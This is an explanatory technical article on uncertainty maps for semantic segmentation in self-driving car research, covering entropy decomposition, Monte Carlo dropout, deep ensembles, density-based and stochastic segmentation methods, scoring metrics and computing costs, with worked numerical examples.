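# Uncertainty maps for semantic segmentation in self-driving cars: what occlusion, glare, label noise and unfamiliar scenes each produce

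## What a segmentation network outputs, and two ways it can be unsure

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list. In research on self-driving cars, the image comes from a camera on the vehicle, the classes include road, pavement, car, person and sky, and a neural network trained on hand-labelled images does the labelling. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic segmentation from instance segmentation, which also tags each pixel with the individual object it belongs to. Without that tag, two parked cars that overlap in the image come out as a single patch of "car".

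The same network can also produce an uncertainty map, an image in which each pixel's value measures the network's uncertainty about that pixel's class. Researchers commonly compute two such maps, because uncertainty has two broad causes. The camera image may contain too little information to determine the class, as with a distant shape or a stretch of road under glare, or it may be clear but show something that rarely appeared in the training images. Whether the two maps distinguish these cases is partly an experimental question and partly a question of definition, which has to be settled first.

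### From pixels to classes

Two datasets recur in this research. CamVid is just over ten minutes of video from a moving car, with 701 frames labelled by hand in 32 classes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Motion-based Segmentation and Recognition Dataset* page. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, which has 25,000 street images from 50 cities, most of them in Germany. Of these images, 5,000 have fine pixel-by-pixel labels, and the benchmark scores 19 classes.

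A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels. Each enters the network as three colour values, and the network's layers combine it with its surroundings, so that a grey pixel below a car and a grey pixel above a roofline can end up with different classes. At the far end the network gives each pixel 19 raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum,

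$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for class *c*. With only three classes, say, and logits of 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 0 for car, the probabilities come to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding takes the sum slightly over 1). The pixel's label is the class with the highest probability, here road.

That last step discards the probabilities, so a pixel with 0.87 for road and a pixel with 0.40 for road get the same colour on the finished map, provided no other class scored higher. The softmax also forces the probabilities to sum to 1 over the listed classes. Cityscapes has no scored class for animals, so a network trained on it must divide the probability for a cow pixel among road, car, person and the rest, and one of them can still get 0.95. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, warn that such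 normalised scores do not necessarily capture the model's uncertainty. They cite a fatal crash in May 2016 in which an assisted-driving car's perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

### Entropy as a measure of doubt

To make a map, one needs a single number per pixel. The usual choice is Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

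Here *C* is the number of classes. The entropy is zero if one class has probability 1. It is largest when all classes are equally likely, where it equals log *C*, which is 0.693 for two classes and 2.94 for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. The three-class pixel above has an entropy of 0.44. These figures use natural logarithms. Some papers, including *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025), use base 2, which changes only the scale, so that an even split between two classes has an entropy of exactly 1.

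Entropy can be computed from one run of one network, but entropy alone cannot distinguish a pixel that would be ambiguous to any competent network from one that this network has not learned to classify.

### Aleatoric and epistemic

The standard names are aleatoric uncertainty, from the word for chance, and epistemic uncertainty, from the word for knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases. Looking up the word would remove the epistemic uncertainty about its meaning, but the aleatoric uncertainty about the toss would remain however much the person studied.

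In a segmentation network, aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data (noise, missing information, inconsistent labels), and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, and more relevant training data would reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives a self-driving car on an unfamiliar road as its example of epistemic uncertainty.

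What counts as irreducible uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed, so the distinction does not sort pixels into two types. This is why the phrase "of the same kind" matters.

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, note that a more precise sensor can remove aleatoric uncertainty even though more training images cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show geometrically that two classes that overlap when each example has one measured feature can become fully separable once a second feature is added. For example, a pavement and a road of the same grey might be indistinguishable by colour but easy to tell apart by depth, because the pavement stands ten centimetres higher. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a network that receives only colour, but it may vanish if the network also receives depth.

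The label set matters just as much. CamVid has a separate class for lane markings, while Cityscapes includes them in the road class, according to the definitions in the supplement by Cordts and colleagues. The edge of a white line is therefore a class boundary in CamVid but lies inside the road class in Cityscapes. CamVid also separates children from other pedestrians, which is hard to do at eighty metres, and Cityscapes does not make this distinction.

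The choice of model can also cause uncertainty. For example, a network may take in only a small window around each pixel, too small to show whether a grey patch adjoins a carriageway or a shopfront. Every possible setting of its weights might then give 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement. More images would not help, but a network with a wider view might do well on the existing ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman class doubt about the choice of model family as epistemic, though someone who tested only whether more data reduced the uncertainty would call it aleatoric.

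### Splitting the entropy in two

The arithmetic that separates the two maps needs several predictions for the same pixel, from models that all fit the training data reasonably well. They may be separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or repeated runs of one network with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). For *N* predictions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ with average $\bar{p}$, the split is

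$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{average entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric measure is the average entropy, which is the mean of the individual predictions' entropies. The epistemic measure is the mutual information, which is the total minus the average entropy. It is never negative, because averaging distributions can only spread them out or leave them unchanged. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes it as how much the prediction would change if one knew which parameters were correct. When the models agree, knowing that would change nothing, so the mutual information is zero.

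Suppose four models each classify two pixels as road or pavement. The first pixel straddles the line between the road and the foot of a kerb, and all four models assign a probability of 0.5 to each class. The second pixel lies on a kind of paving that rarely appears in the training images. Two models are almost certain it is road, and the other two are almost certain it is pavement.

| | Kerb pixel | Unfamiliar paving |
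|---|---|---|
| Predictions (road/pavement) | 0.5/0.5 from all four | 0.99/0.01 from two, 0.01/0.99 from two |
| Averaged prediction | 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 |

The two pixels look identical in the averaged prediction and on a map of total entropy. Splitting the entropy puts all of the kerb pixel's uncertainty on the aleatoric map and about 92% of the paving pixel's uncertainty on the epistemic map.

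With only a few models, the numbers are also subject to mathematical limits, whatever the scene. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of models, whichever is smaller. With four models and 19 classes, mutual information can therefore never exceed 1.39, while total entropy can reach 2.94, so it would be a mistake to compare the brightness of the two maps as if they shared a scale. If each of four models puts all its probability on one of two classes, the vote can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, and the total entropy can only be 0, 0.562 or 0.693. Values in between require at least one model to split its probability between the classes, which raises the average entropy. This coupling occurs where the average entropy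 is at most log(2)/*N*, or 0.173 for four models. The paving pixel has an average entropy of 0.056, so its two numbers cannot vary independently.

### Where the split comes from

Before it was applied to images, the formula was used in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled example a person should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) sought the example whose label would give the most information about the model's parameters, an aim they trace to Lindley in 1956 and, in machine learning, to MacKay in 1992. Computing this directly is laborious because it requires the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters, and a new update of that distribution for every candidate example and every possible label.

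Their way round it was to notice that the quantity is a mutual information, and mutual information is symmetric. What the label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label:

$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[\theta \mid y, x, D] \;=\; H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, *D* for the training data, *x* for the candidate example and *y* for its label. The right-hand side involves only entropies over classes, which take little computation, and is the same total entropy minus average entropy as in the two-pixel table. Houlsby and colleagues read it as a search for examples on which the plausible models are individually confident but disagree with each other. They acknowledge an earlier method, by Sebastiani and Wynn in 2000, that worked with outputs in the same way, though for regression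 with constant noise, where the average-entropy term is the same everywhere and drops out. Applied to classification without that term, the method keeps selecting places to label that are merely noisy. In the street example, it would rank the kerb pixel as highly as the paving pixel.

Houlsby and colleagues wrote about model uncertainty and observation uncertainty, and the words aleatoric and epistemic were applied to the formula later. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) credits Gal's 2016 work with stating that total uncertainty is the sum of the two, and a 2017 paper by Gal and co-authors with explicitly linking this to Houlsby's expression. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) then derived the split under those names for networks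 with an extra random input, along with a parallel version that uses variance instead of entropy. The quantity itself dates to 1956, the form that suits a classifier to 2011 at the latest, and the labels to 2016 and 2017.

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the labels overstate what the two quantities measure. If aleatoric uncertainty means the doubt that would remain after unlimited data, then the average entropy of today's models only estimates it, possibly badly. Suppose, for the paving pixel, that local builders use the same stones for lanes and pavements, and that after thousands of labelled examples all four models settle on 0.5/0.5. The total entropy is still 0.693, but the average entropy has risen from 0.056 to 0.693 and the mutual information has fallen from 0.637 to zero. The extra data made the models agree without reducing the total doubt, so the 0.637 on the epistemic map was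 never reducible doubt about the class. On their reading, mutual information is closer to a measure of how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what Houlsby's group wanted it for.

Others question whether a two-way division makes sense at all. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports proposals for different taxonomies, and also a reply that the division is sound but the current mathematics is flawed. The two maps can still be useful, but calling average entropy "aleatoric" and mutual information "epistemic" requires evidence that these calculated quantities match the causes those labels name.

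### How researchers score the maps

The predicted class labels can be checked against human annotations. Cordts and colleagues score each class by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator gave to the class divided by the number that either gave to it. The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over classes. The score excludes pixels that the annotators marked "void" because their content was unclear or fitted no scored class.

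An uncertainty map has no answer key, because nobody can label a pixel with how much doubt a network should have about it. Mukhoti and Gal conclude that the map must be judged by the accuracy of the predictions it accompanies. They want confident predictions to be correct but allow unconfident ones to be either correct or wrong. In practice, researchers choose something a good map should help detect, such as errors or unknown objects, and measure how well it does. Ten invented pixels, listed in order of confidence (the probability of the predicted class), illustrate the usual scores.

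| Pixel | True class | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | road | road | 0.99 |
| 2 | road | road | 0.98 |
| 3 | road | road | 0.97 |
| 4 | pavement | pavement | 0.96 |
| 5 | road | road | 0.95 |
| 6 | pavement | pavement | 0.90 |
| 7 | pavement | road (wrong) | 0.85 |
| 8 | road | road | 0.80 |
| 9 | pavement | pavement | 0.60 |
| 10 | road | pavement (wrong) | 0.55 |

Eight of the ten labels are right, so the accuracy is 80%. For road, five pixels are correct out of the seven that are road in truth or in prediction, which gives an IoU of 0.71. For pavement, three out of five are correct, which gives 0.60. The mean of the two, the mIoU, is 0.66, well below the accuracy because each mistake counts against both classes.

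Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches its actual rate of correct predictions. To compute the calibration error, researchers sort the pixels by confidence, divide them into bins, and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Real studies use more bins, but this example uses two bins of five pixels. Pixels 1 to 5 have a mean confidence of 0.97 and are all correct, a gap of 0.03. Pixels 6 to 10 have a mean confidence of 0.74 and are 60% correct, a gap of 0.14. The bins are the same size, so the calibration error is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.085.

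AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect map gives 1. If low confidence counts as high uncertainty, pixel 10 outranks all eight correct pixels and pixel 7 outranks six of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

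FPR@95 is the share of negatives wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of positives, and lower is better. With only two errors, catching 95% means catching both, so the threshold must drop to the uncertainty of pixel 7. That also flags pixels 8 and 9, two of the eight correct ones, so the FPR@95 is 25%. A map can have a good AUROC and still have a poor FPR@95 if it assigns low uncertainty to a few of the positives. In tests on unfamiliar objects, the positives are the pixels of those objects, and the calculation is the same.

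Testing the split requires comparing maps across tasks, because none of these scores can test it on a single map. For example, the kerb pixel and the paving pixel have the same averaged prediction, so a calibration score computed from that prediction cannot distinguish them. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) set out which measure should do best at each task: mutual information at detecting out-of-distribution images (those unlike the training data), average entropy at predicting where human annotators disagree, and total entropy at calibration. If average entropy does best at detecting unfamiliar images, there is a problem with either the separation or the theory behind it.

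Comparison with annotators is the closest thing to a direct check on the aleatoric map, but it requires several people to label the same image. The medical scans that Christensen's group used have four or five annotations each, while road images rarely have that many. To check annotation quality, Cordts and colleagues had different people make two fine annotations for each of 30 Cityscapes images, and these agreed on 96% of the pixels. The other 4,970 images have one fine annotation each.

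## How a network computes the two maps

Because the training data has no labels for uncertainty, a network has to learn aleatoric uncertainty from the class labels. Kendall and Gal achieved this by changing the loss, the number that training reduces. Their method is easiest to follow in regression, where a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. Their regression network predicted depth, the distance from the camera to whatever a pixel shows.

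### Learning a variance from errors

For every pixel *i*, the network outputs a depth $\hat y_i$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$. With true depths $y_i$ and *D* pixels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma_i^2\right]$$

A higher variance shrinks the error term but increases the logarithm. For a single pixel, the two effects add up as follows.

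| Predicted variance | Loss if the error is 2 m | Loss if the error is 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 197.70 | −1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 2.30 |

The loss is lowest where the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 for the larger error and 0.01 for the smaller. Without the logarithm, the network could reduce the loss to zero by predicting an infinite variance everywhere. With the logarithm, a needlessly high variance gives a loss of 2.30 on a pixel where the lowest possible loss is −1.80.

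The network has to predict the variance from the image alone, so its best prediction for pixels that look alike is their average squared error. During training, the predicted variance falls where the depth errors shrink and stays high where they persist, as they might along the outlines of distant trees. Kendall and Gal therefore need true depths but no "uncertainty labels". However, the variance is learned from errors on the training images, so a network that had memorised its training labels would learn variances too small for new scenes.

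Dividing by the variance also affects how the network learns depth. An error of 2 m on a pixel with a variance of 4 produces the same correction to the predicted depth as an error of 0.5 m on a pixel with a variance of 1. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation. It limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also weakens the correction on difficult pixels that the network could learn, because a high variance has the same effect whatever caused the error.

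In practice the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. In their depth experiments, Kendall and Gal also replaced squared errors with absolute errors, which usually gave better results.

### Noise on the logits

A class label is not a quantity, so a segmentation network has no error in metres to divide by a variance. Kendall and Gal put the variance on the logits instead. For each pixel, the network outputs a mean and a variance for every class, which makes 38 numbers for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. The program draws Gaussian noise of the predicted size, adds it to the means, applies the softmax to each noisy set of logits and averages the resulting probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the averaged probability of the labelled class:

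$$\hat{x}_{i,t} = f_i + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{x}_{i,t})_{c_i}$$

Here $f_i$ contains the mean logits of pixel *i*, $\sigma_i$ contains their standard deviations, $c_i$ is the pixel's labelled class, and *T* is the number of draws.

Suppose a pixel has only two possible classes, road and pavement. The mean logit is 2 for road and 0 for pavement, and both logits have a standard deviation of 2. Four draws of the logits might look like this.

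| Noise on road, pavement | Noisy logits | Probability of road |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 3, −1 | 0.98 |
| −2, +1 | 0, 1 | 0.27 |
| +2, +2 | 4, 2 | 0.88 |
| −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.73 |

The average probability of road is 0.72, compared with 0.88 from the logits without noise. The noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.33 if the label is road, and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.26 if the label is pavement. Over many similar pixels, the noise reduces the total loss if more than about 19% of them are labelled pavement. The formula needs no separate log-variance term, because noise already raises the loss on every pixel that the network gets right.

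The aleatoric map is then the entropy of the averaged probabilities. A network without noise could output the same 0.72 by lowering the road logit from 2 to 0.92. Kendall and Gal concede that classifiers with this noise are "peculiar models", because every classifier already has uncertainty that depends on the input. For a single pixel, a plain softmax can express any class probabilities that the noisy version can. The noise must therefore help through training, where it softens the effect of labels that contradict the prediction, much as the variance does for depth.

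Many researchers therefore leave the noise out. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) treats the ordinary softmax output as the aleatoric part of the model and adds only a method for estimating epistemic uncertainty.

### When a whole region is in doubt

If the noise added to one pixel's logits depends on the noise added to its neighbours' logits, a network can represent how the classes of those pixels vary together, which a softmax alone cannot do. Suppose a grey strip beside the carriageway is either all road or all pavement, with equal probability. A network can correctly give every pixel in the strip a probability of 0.5 for each class, but drawing each pixel's class independently will usually produce a speckled mixture of road and pavement, which is impossible in this case. Even in a strip of seven pixels,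 independent draws all agree only once in 64 tries on average.

Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, address this by having the network predict one joint Gaussian distribution over all the logits in the image. A full table of how each logit varies with every other would be far too large. A Cityscapes image has about 40 million logits, so the table would have some 1.6 quadrillion entries. They approximate it as

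$$\Sigma = PP^{\top} + D$$

where *D* is independent noise for each logit and *P* has only a few columns, ten in their medical experiments. Each column is a map as large as the logit map itself. To draw a sample, the program multiplies each column by a single random number and adds the results to the mean logits. If one column has high values for road and low values for pavement all along the grey strip, a positive random number turns the whole strip into road and a negative one turns it all into pavement.

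The loss has to change as well. Kendall and Gal average the probability of each pixel over the draws and then combine the pixels. Monteiro and colleagues first multiply the probabilities of all the pixels within each draw, and only then average over the *M* draws:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_i p(y_i \mid \eta_i^{(m)})$$

Here $\eta_i^{(m)}$ holds the logits of pixel *i* in draw *m*. Suppose one draw predicts road for the whole seven-pixel strip, another predicts pavement, and the label is road throughout. Averaging pixel by pixel gives seven probabilities of 0.5 and a loss of 4.85. Averaging whole draws gives a single probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Averaging whole draws therefore rewards a network for getting an entire region right in the same draw.

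Monteiro and colleagues tested almost exactly this case on a line of 21 pixels, whose middle seven were all on in one label map and all off in the other. With independent noise, the model reached a log-likelihood of −4.87, close to −4.85, the best possible for any independent model. With correlated noise, it reached −0.93, against a theoretical best of −0.69. The independent model still found the right probability for each pixel, so an entropy map would look much the same for both models. The difference appears only in the segmentations drawn from them.

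Independent noise almost disappeared during training on lung scans that four radiologists had each annotated. Monteiro's group measured sample diversity as one minus the IoU between pairs of samples. The radiologists' annotations scored 0.399. After training on one annotation per scan, the correlated model also scored 0.399 and the independent model scored 0.001. After training on all four annotations, the correlated model scored 0.609, so its samples varied more than the radiologists' annotations. By a separate measure, though, its samples as a whole matched those annotations more closely than after training on one.

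The method needs only one pass through the network. Monteiro and colleagues describe its overhead as minimal, but they worked with medical images, which they processed in small slices or blocks. At full Cityscapes resolution, ten columns would hold about 400 million numbers, so a driving system would probably have to predict them at a coarser scale. Monteiro and colleagues argue that autonomous vehicles need correlated uncertainty, because doubt about whether a region is a pedestrian should apply to all of its pixels together.

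*Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) applies the approach to aerial and satellite images and presents it as an extension of Kendall and Gal's logit noise. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) replaces the small, fixed number of columns with a learned transformation that can represent more complicated dependencies between pixels.

### Monte Carlo dropout

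Adding noise to the logits leaves the network's weights fixed, so it cannot show whether a different, equally plausible set of weights would have given another answer. In Bayesian terms, the training data define a distribution over possible weights, and epistemic uncertainty is how much the predictions vary across that distribution. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods sample a few networks from an approximation to it.

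Monte Carlo dropout works with a network that has already been trained. Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. Each training step switches off a random selection of units, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and rescale the weights to compensate. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that leaving dropout on after training approximates Bayesian inference, with each random pattern of switched-off units acting as one draw from the distribution over weights.

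Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015), in *Bayesian SegNet*, used this to map uncertainty in road scenes. They passed the same image through the network repeatedly, each time switching off a new random half of the units in each dropout layer, and averaged the softmax probabilities to get the segmentation. For the uncertainty map, they computed the variance of each class's probability across passes and averaged it over the classes. They also tried counting how many passes agreed with the final label, but this gave a cruder map in which pixels looked either certain or uncertain.

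Later work often replaces the variance with mutual information. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) computes it from 30 passes and argues that variance cannot distinguish passes that disagree from passes that all give about 0.5. That objection applies to the variance of the averaged prediction, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, but Kendall's group mapped the variance between passes, which is zero whenever the passes agree.

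The two branches can also run together. In the combined model of Kendall and Gal, each dropout pass outputs its own prediction and its own variance. For depth, the total variance over *T* passes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat y_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{spread between passes}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}}$$

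If three passes put a pixel at 20, 22 and 24 metres, with predicted variances of 1, 1 and 4, the epistemic part is 2.67 and the aleatoric part is 2. For segmentation, Kendall and Gal use entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the logits between passes to measure epistemic uncertainty. These two measures have different units, so they can't be added to give a total, unlike average entropy and mutual information.

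Using dropout requires several choices that the training data do not determine, including where to put it. Kendall and colleagues tried different positions in a small network on CamVid. The network reached an mIoU of 46.4% without dropout, 54.0% with dropout after every block of layers, which held back learning too much, and 55.8% with dropout in only the middle four encoder and decoder blocks. They suggest that varying the early layers adds little because those layers detect edges and corners, which any plausible network would detect in the same way. The uncertainty maps looked similar wherever they put the dropout.

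Engineers also choose how many passes to run. In the same study, averaging the passes beat the usual rescaled network after about six passes and stopped improving after about 40. Those figures are for label accuracy, and a stable uncertainty map may need a different number. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, used two passes of a larger network and found no better calibration with up to 20. They also found that a higher dropout rate improved calibration but lowered accuracy, and settled on 0.1. The overall brightness of the epistemic map depends partly on the dropout rate an engineer chooses, so comparing pixels within one map is safer than treating any single value as an absolute measure of doubt.

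### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks, usually with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Each network labels the image, and the program averages their probabilities. It then computes the epistemic map from the networks' disagreement, using the same formula as for dropout.

The random starts matter because the loss of a large network has many low points, and separate training runs tend to end in different ones. Two networks can label the training images equally well while relying on different features, so they may disagree on an unfamiliar image. The thinned networks in Monte Carlo dropout, by contrast, all come from a single training run. Gustafsson and colleagues found that ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates in their tests, and they attribute this to the variety among separately trained networks. They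 also argue that an ensemble is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and that its quality depends on how well the trained networks' weights represent the full range of plausible weights.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and running time of a single network, though its members can be trained in parallel. Gustafsson's group suggest sharing the early layers between members or removing unneeded weights to reduce the computation.

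Neither an ensemble nor dropout guarantees that predictions will disagree on an unfamiliar object. If every member of an ensemble has learned to label large smooth shapes on the road as cars, they may all label an overturned boat as a car with high confidence, in which case the mutual information will be close to zero.

### Density in feature space

Another approach measures directly how far a pixel lies from the training data. Before the final layer computes the logits, each pixel has a list of numbers called its features, and pixels of the same class tend to have similar features. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, run all the training images through the finished network once and fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. For a new pixel with features *z*, the density is

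$$p(z) = \sum_c p(z \mid c)\,p(c)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the share of training pixels in class *c*. If the density is low, few training pixels had similar features, and the method reports high epistemic uncertainty. The softmax entropy of the same pass serves as the aleatoric map. A pixel on a kerb could then have a high density and a high entropy, because the network has seen thousands of kerbs and still cannot tell which side of the line this pixel belongs to.

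The method depends on the network giving different features to different kinds of object. Training teaches the network to separate the listed classes, but does not require it to preserve differences between a car and an object that has no class. The network may therefore give an overturned boat the features of a car, which researchers call feature collapse. The density is then high, and the map does not mark the boat as unfamiliar. The remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires the distance between two inputs' features to stay between two fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the image from producing large changes in the features.

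Mukhoti and colleagues also assume that a pixel's position in the image does not matter, which lets them fit one Gaussian per class instead of one per class at each position. They checked this on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, by comparing pairs of distant pixels. A class's average features at one position were closer to its average features at the other than to those of any other class. Road images have a more regular layout, with the sky at the top and the road at the bottom, so the assumption would need to be checked separately on them. A single Gaussian may also be too simple for a class such as "building", which covers both glass towers and brick cottages.

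*Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (2022) cites evidence that one-pass methods of this kind are less reliable than Bayesian methods on unfamiliar data and in segmentation.

Evidential networks also need only one pass, but they do not use density. They output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A wide distribution means that the network has found little evidence for any class, and a short formula converts the width into an uncertainty value without sampling. *Invascal* (2026) applies evidential networks to laser scans.

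In *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference*, Carvalho, Clark and colleagues (2020) train a network to output the mean and spread of its logits directly. During training, they add noise to a copy of one image in each batch and pull the outputs for that copy towards a preset distribution that represents not knowing. Good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar scenes therefore depend on choosing that distribution well and on how closely the noisy copies resemble the unfamiliar things a car meets. For example, a noisy image of an empty road does not look much like a road with a cow on it.

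### What the maps cost to compute

The network that Kendall and Gal used in 2017 took 150 milliseconds to process a 640 by 480 pixel image. Their aleatoric branch added negligible time, because the noise is added after the layers that need the most computation. Fifty dropout passes often made the network 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels just over 100 metres.

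The slowdown depends on where the dropout layers are. Kendall and Gal point out that in ResNet-type networks only the last few layers contain dropout, so only those layers need to run more than once. Their own network, a DenseNet, had dropout throughout, so the whole network had to run on every pass. It also used too much memory for the graphics processor to run many passes in parallel.

The table below gives per-image times from other studies, which show how much the penalty varies. Times are comparable only within a row because hardware and image size differ between rows.

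| Study | Plain network | Several passes or networks | One-pass method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues, CamVid-type network | 35 ms | 90 ms (10 dropout passes) | – |
| Carvalho and colleagues, CamVid | 112 ms | 5,764 ms (50 dropout passes) | 129 ms |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, Pascal VOC | 275 ms | 1,577 ms (5 dropout passes), 876 ms (3 networks) | 264 ms |

Carvalho's result, 52 times the plain network's running time, closely matches the 50-fold figure, while their one-pass method took only 15% longer than the plain network. Kendall's ten passes took 2.6 times as long as one. Kendall and colleagues note that running the passes in parallel reduces the time, which also depends on the implementation. In the last row, the density method appears slightly faster than the plain network even though it does more computation, so the two are best treated as equal in speed.

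Mukhoti and colleagues treat about 200 milliseconds per image, or five predictions a second, as the limit for real-time use. Even their plain network was slower than this on their hardware, although they had not tuned any of the methods for speed. An uncertainty method that adds little computation helps only if the underlying network is already fast enough.

Faster networks have since changed the baseline for comparison. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses Cityscapes to test a segmentation network built on SAM 2, a large general-purpose image model.

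| Method | Time per image | mIoU | Calibration error | Wrong predictions flagged as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59 ms | 76.55% | 0.95% | 76.18% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 76.84% | 1.76% | 81.32% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 656 ms | 76.10% | 1.30% | 80.18% |

Test-time augmentation runs the network on altered copies of the image, such as mirrored ones, and compares the results. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 0.8 metres while the plain network runs and 9 metres while the dropout version does. The dropout version, which takes about half a second longer, flagged four percentage points more of the errors but had slightly worse accuracy and calibration. Evidential learning needs only one pass, but in the Cityscapes examples that the study shows, it produced the least accurate segmentations and spread its uncertainty widely over the image.

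There is some evidence from medical imaging that a small add-on can keep computing time low. *SegWithU* (2026) adds about 100,000 parameters to an existing network and estimates uncertainty in one pass. On a set of heart scans it took 0.23 seconds, compared with 1.25 for Monte Carlo dropout and 1.72 for an ensemble.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts combines several networks as an ensemble does, but a further small network, the gate, decides how much weight each one gets for a particular image. Pavlitska and colleagues trained one expert on city streets and another on motorways, using A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi. They then froze both experts and trained the gate on the two kinds of scene together. The combined probability of class *c* for an image *x* is

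$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{e} w_e(x)\,p_e(c \mid x)$$

where $w_e(x)$ is the weight of expert *e*.

The weights matter for the uncertainty map because the experts were trained on different scenes. For example, with only two possible classes, the motorway expert might give a pixel in a motorway image a probability of 0.95 for road, while the city expert gives it 0.20. A plain average gives 0.575 and an entropy of 0.68, close to the maximum. If the gate gives the motorway expert a weight of 0.9, the probability is 0.875 and the entropy drops to 0.38. The plain average would therefore show high uncertainty in a scene the system has learned, only because the city expert is unfamiliar with it.

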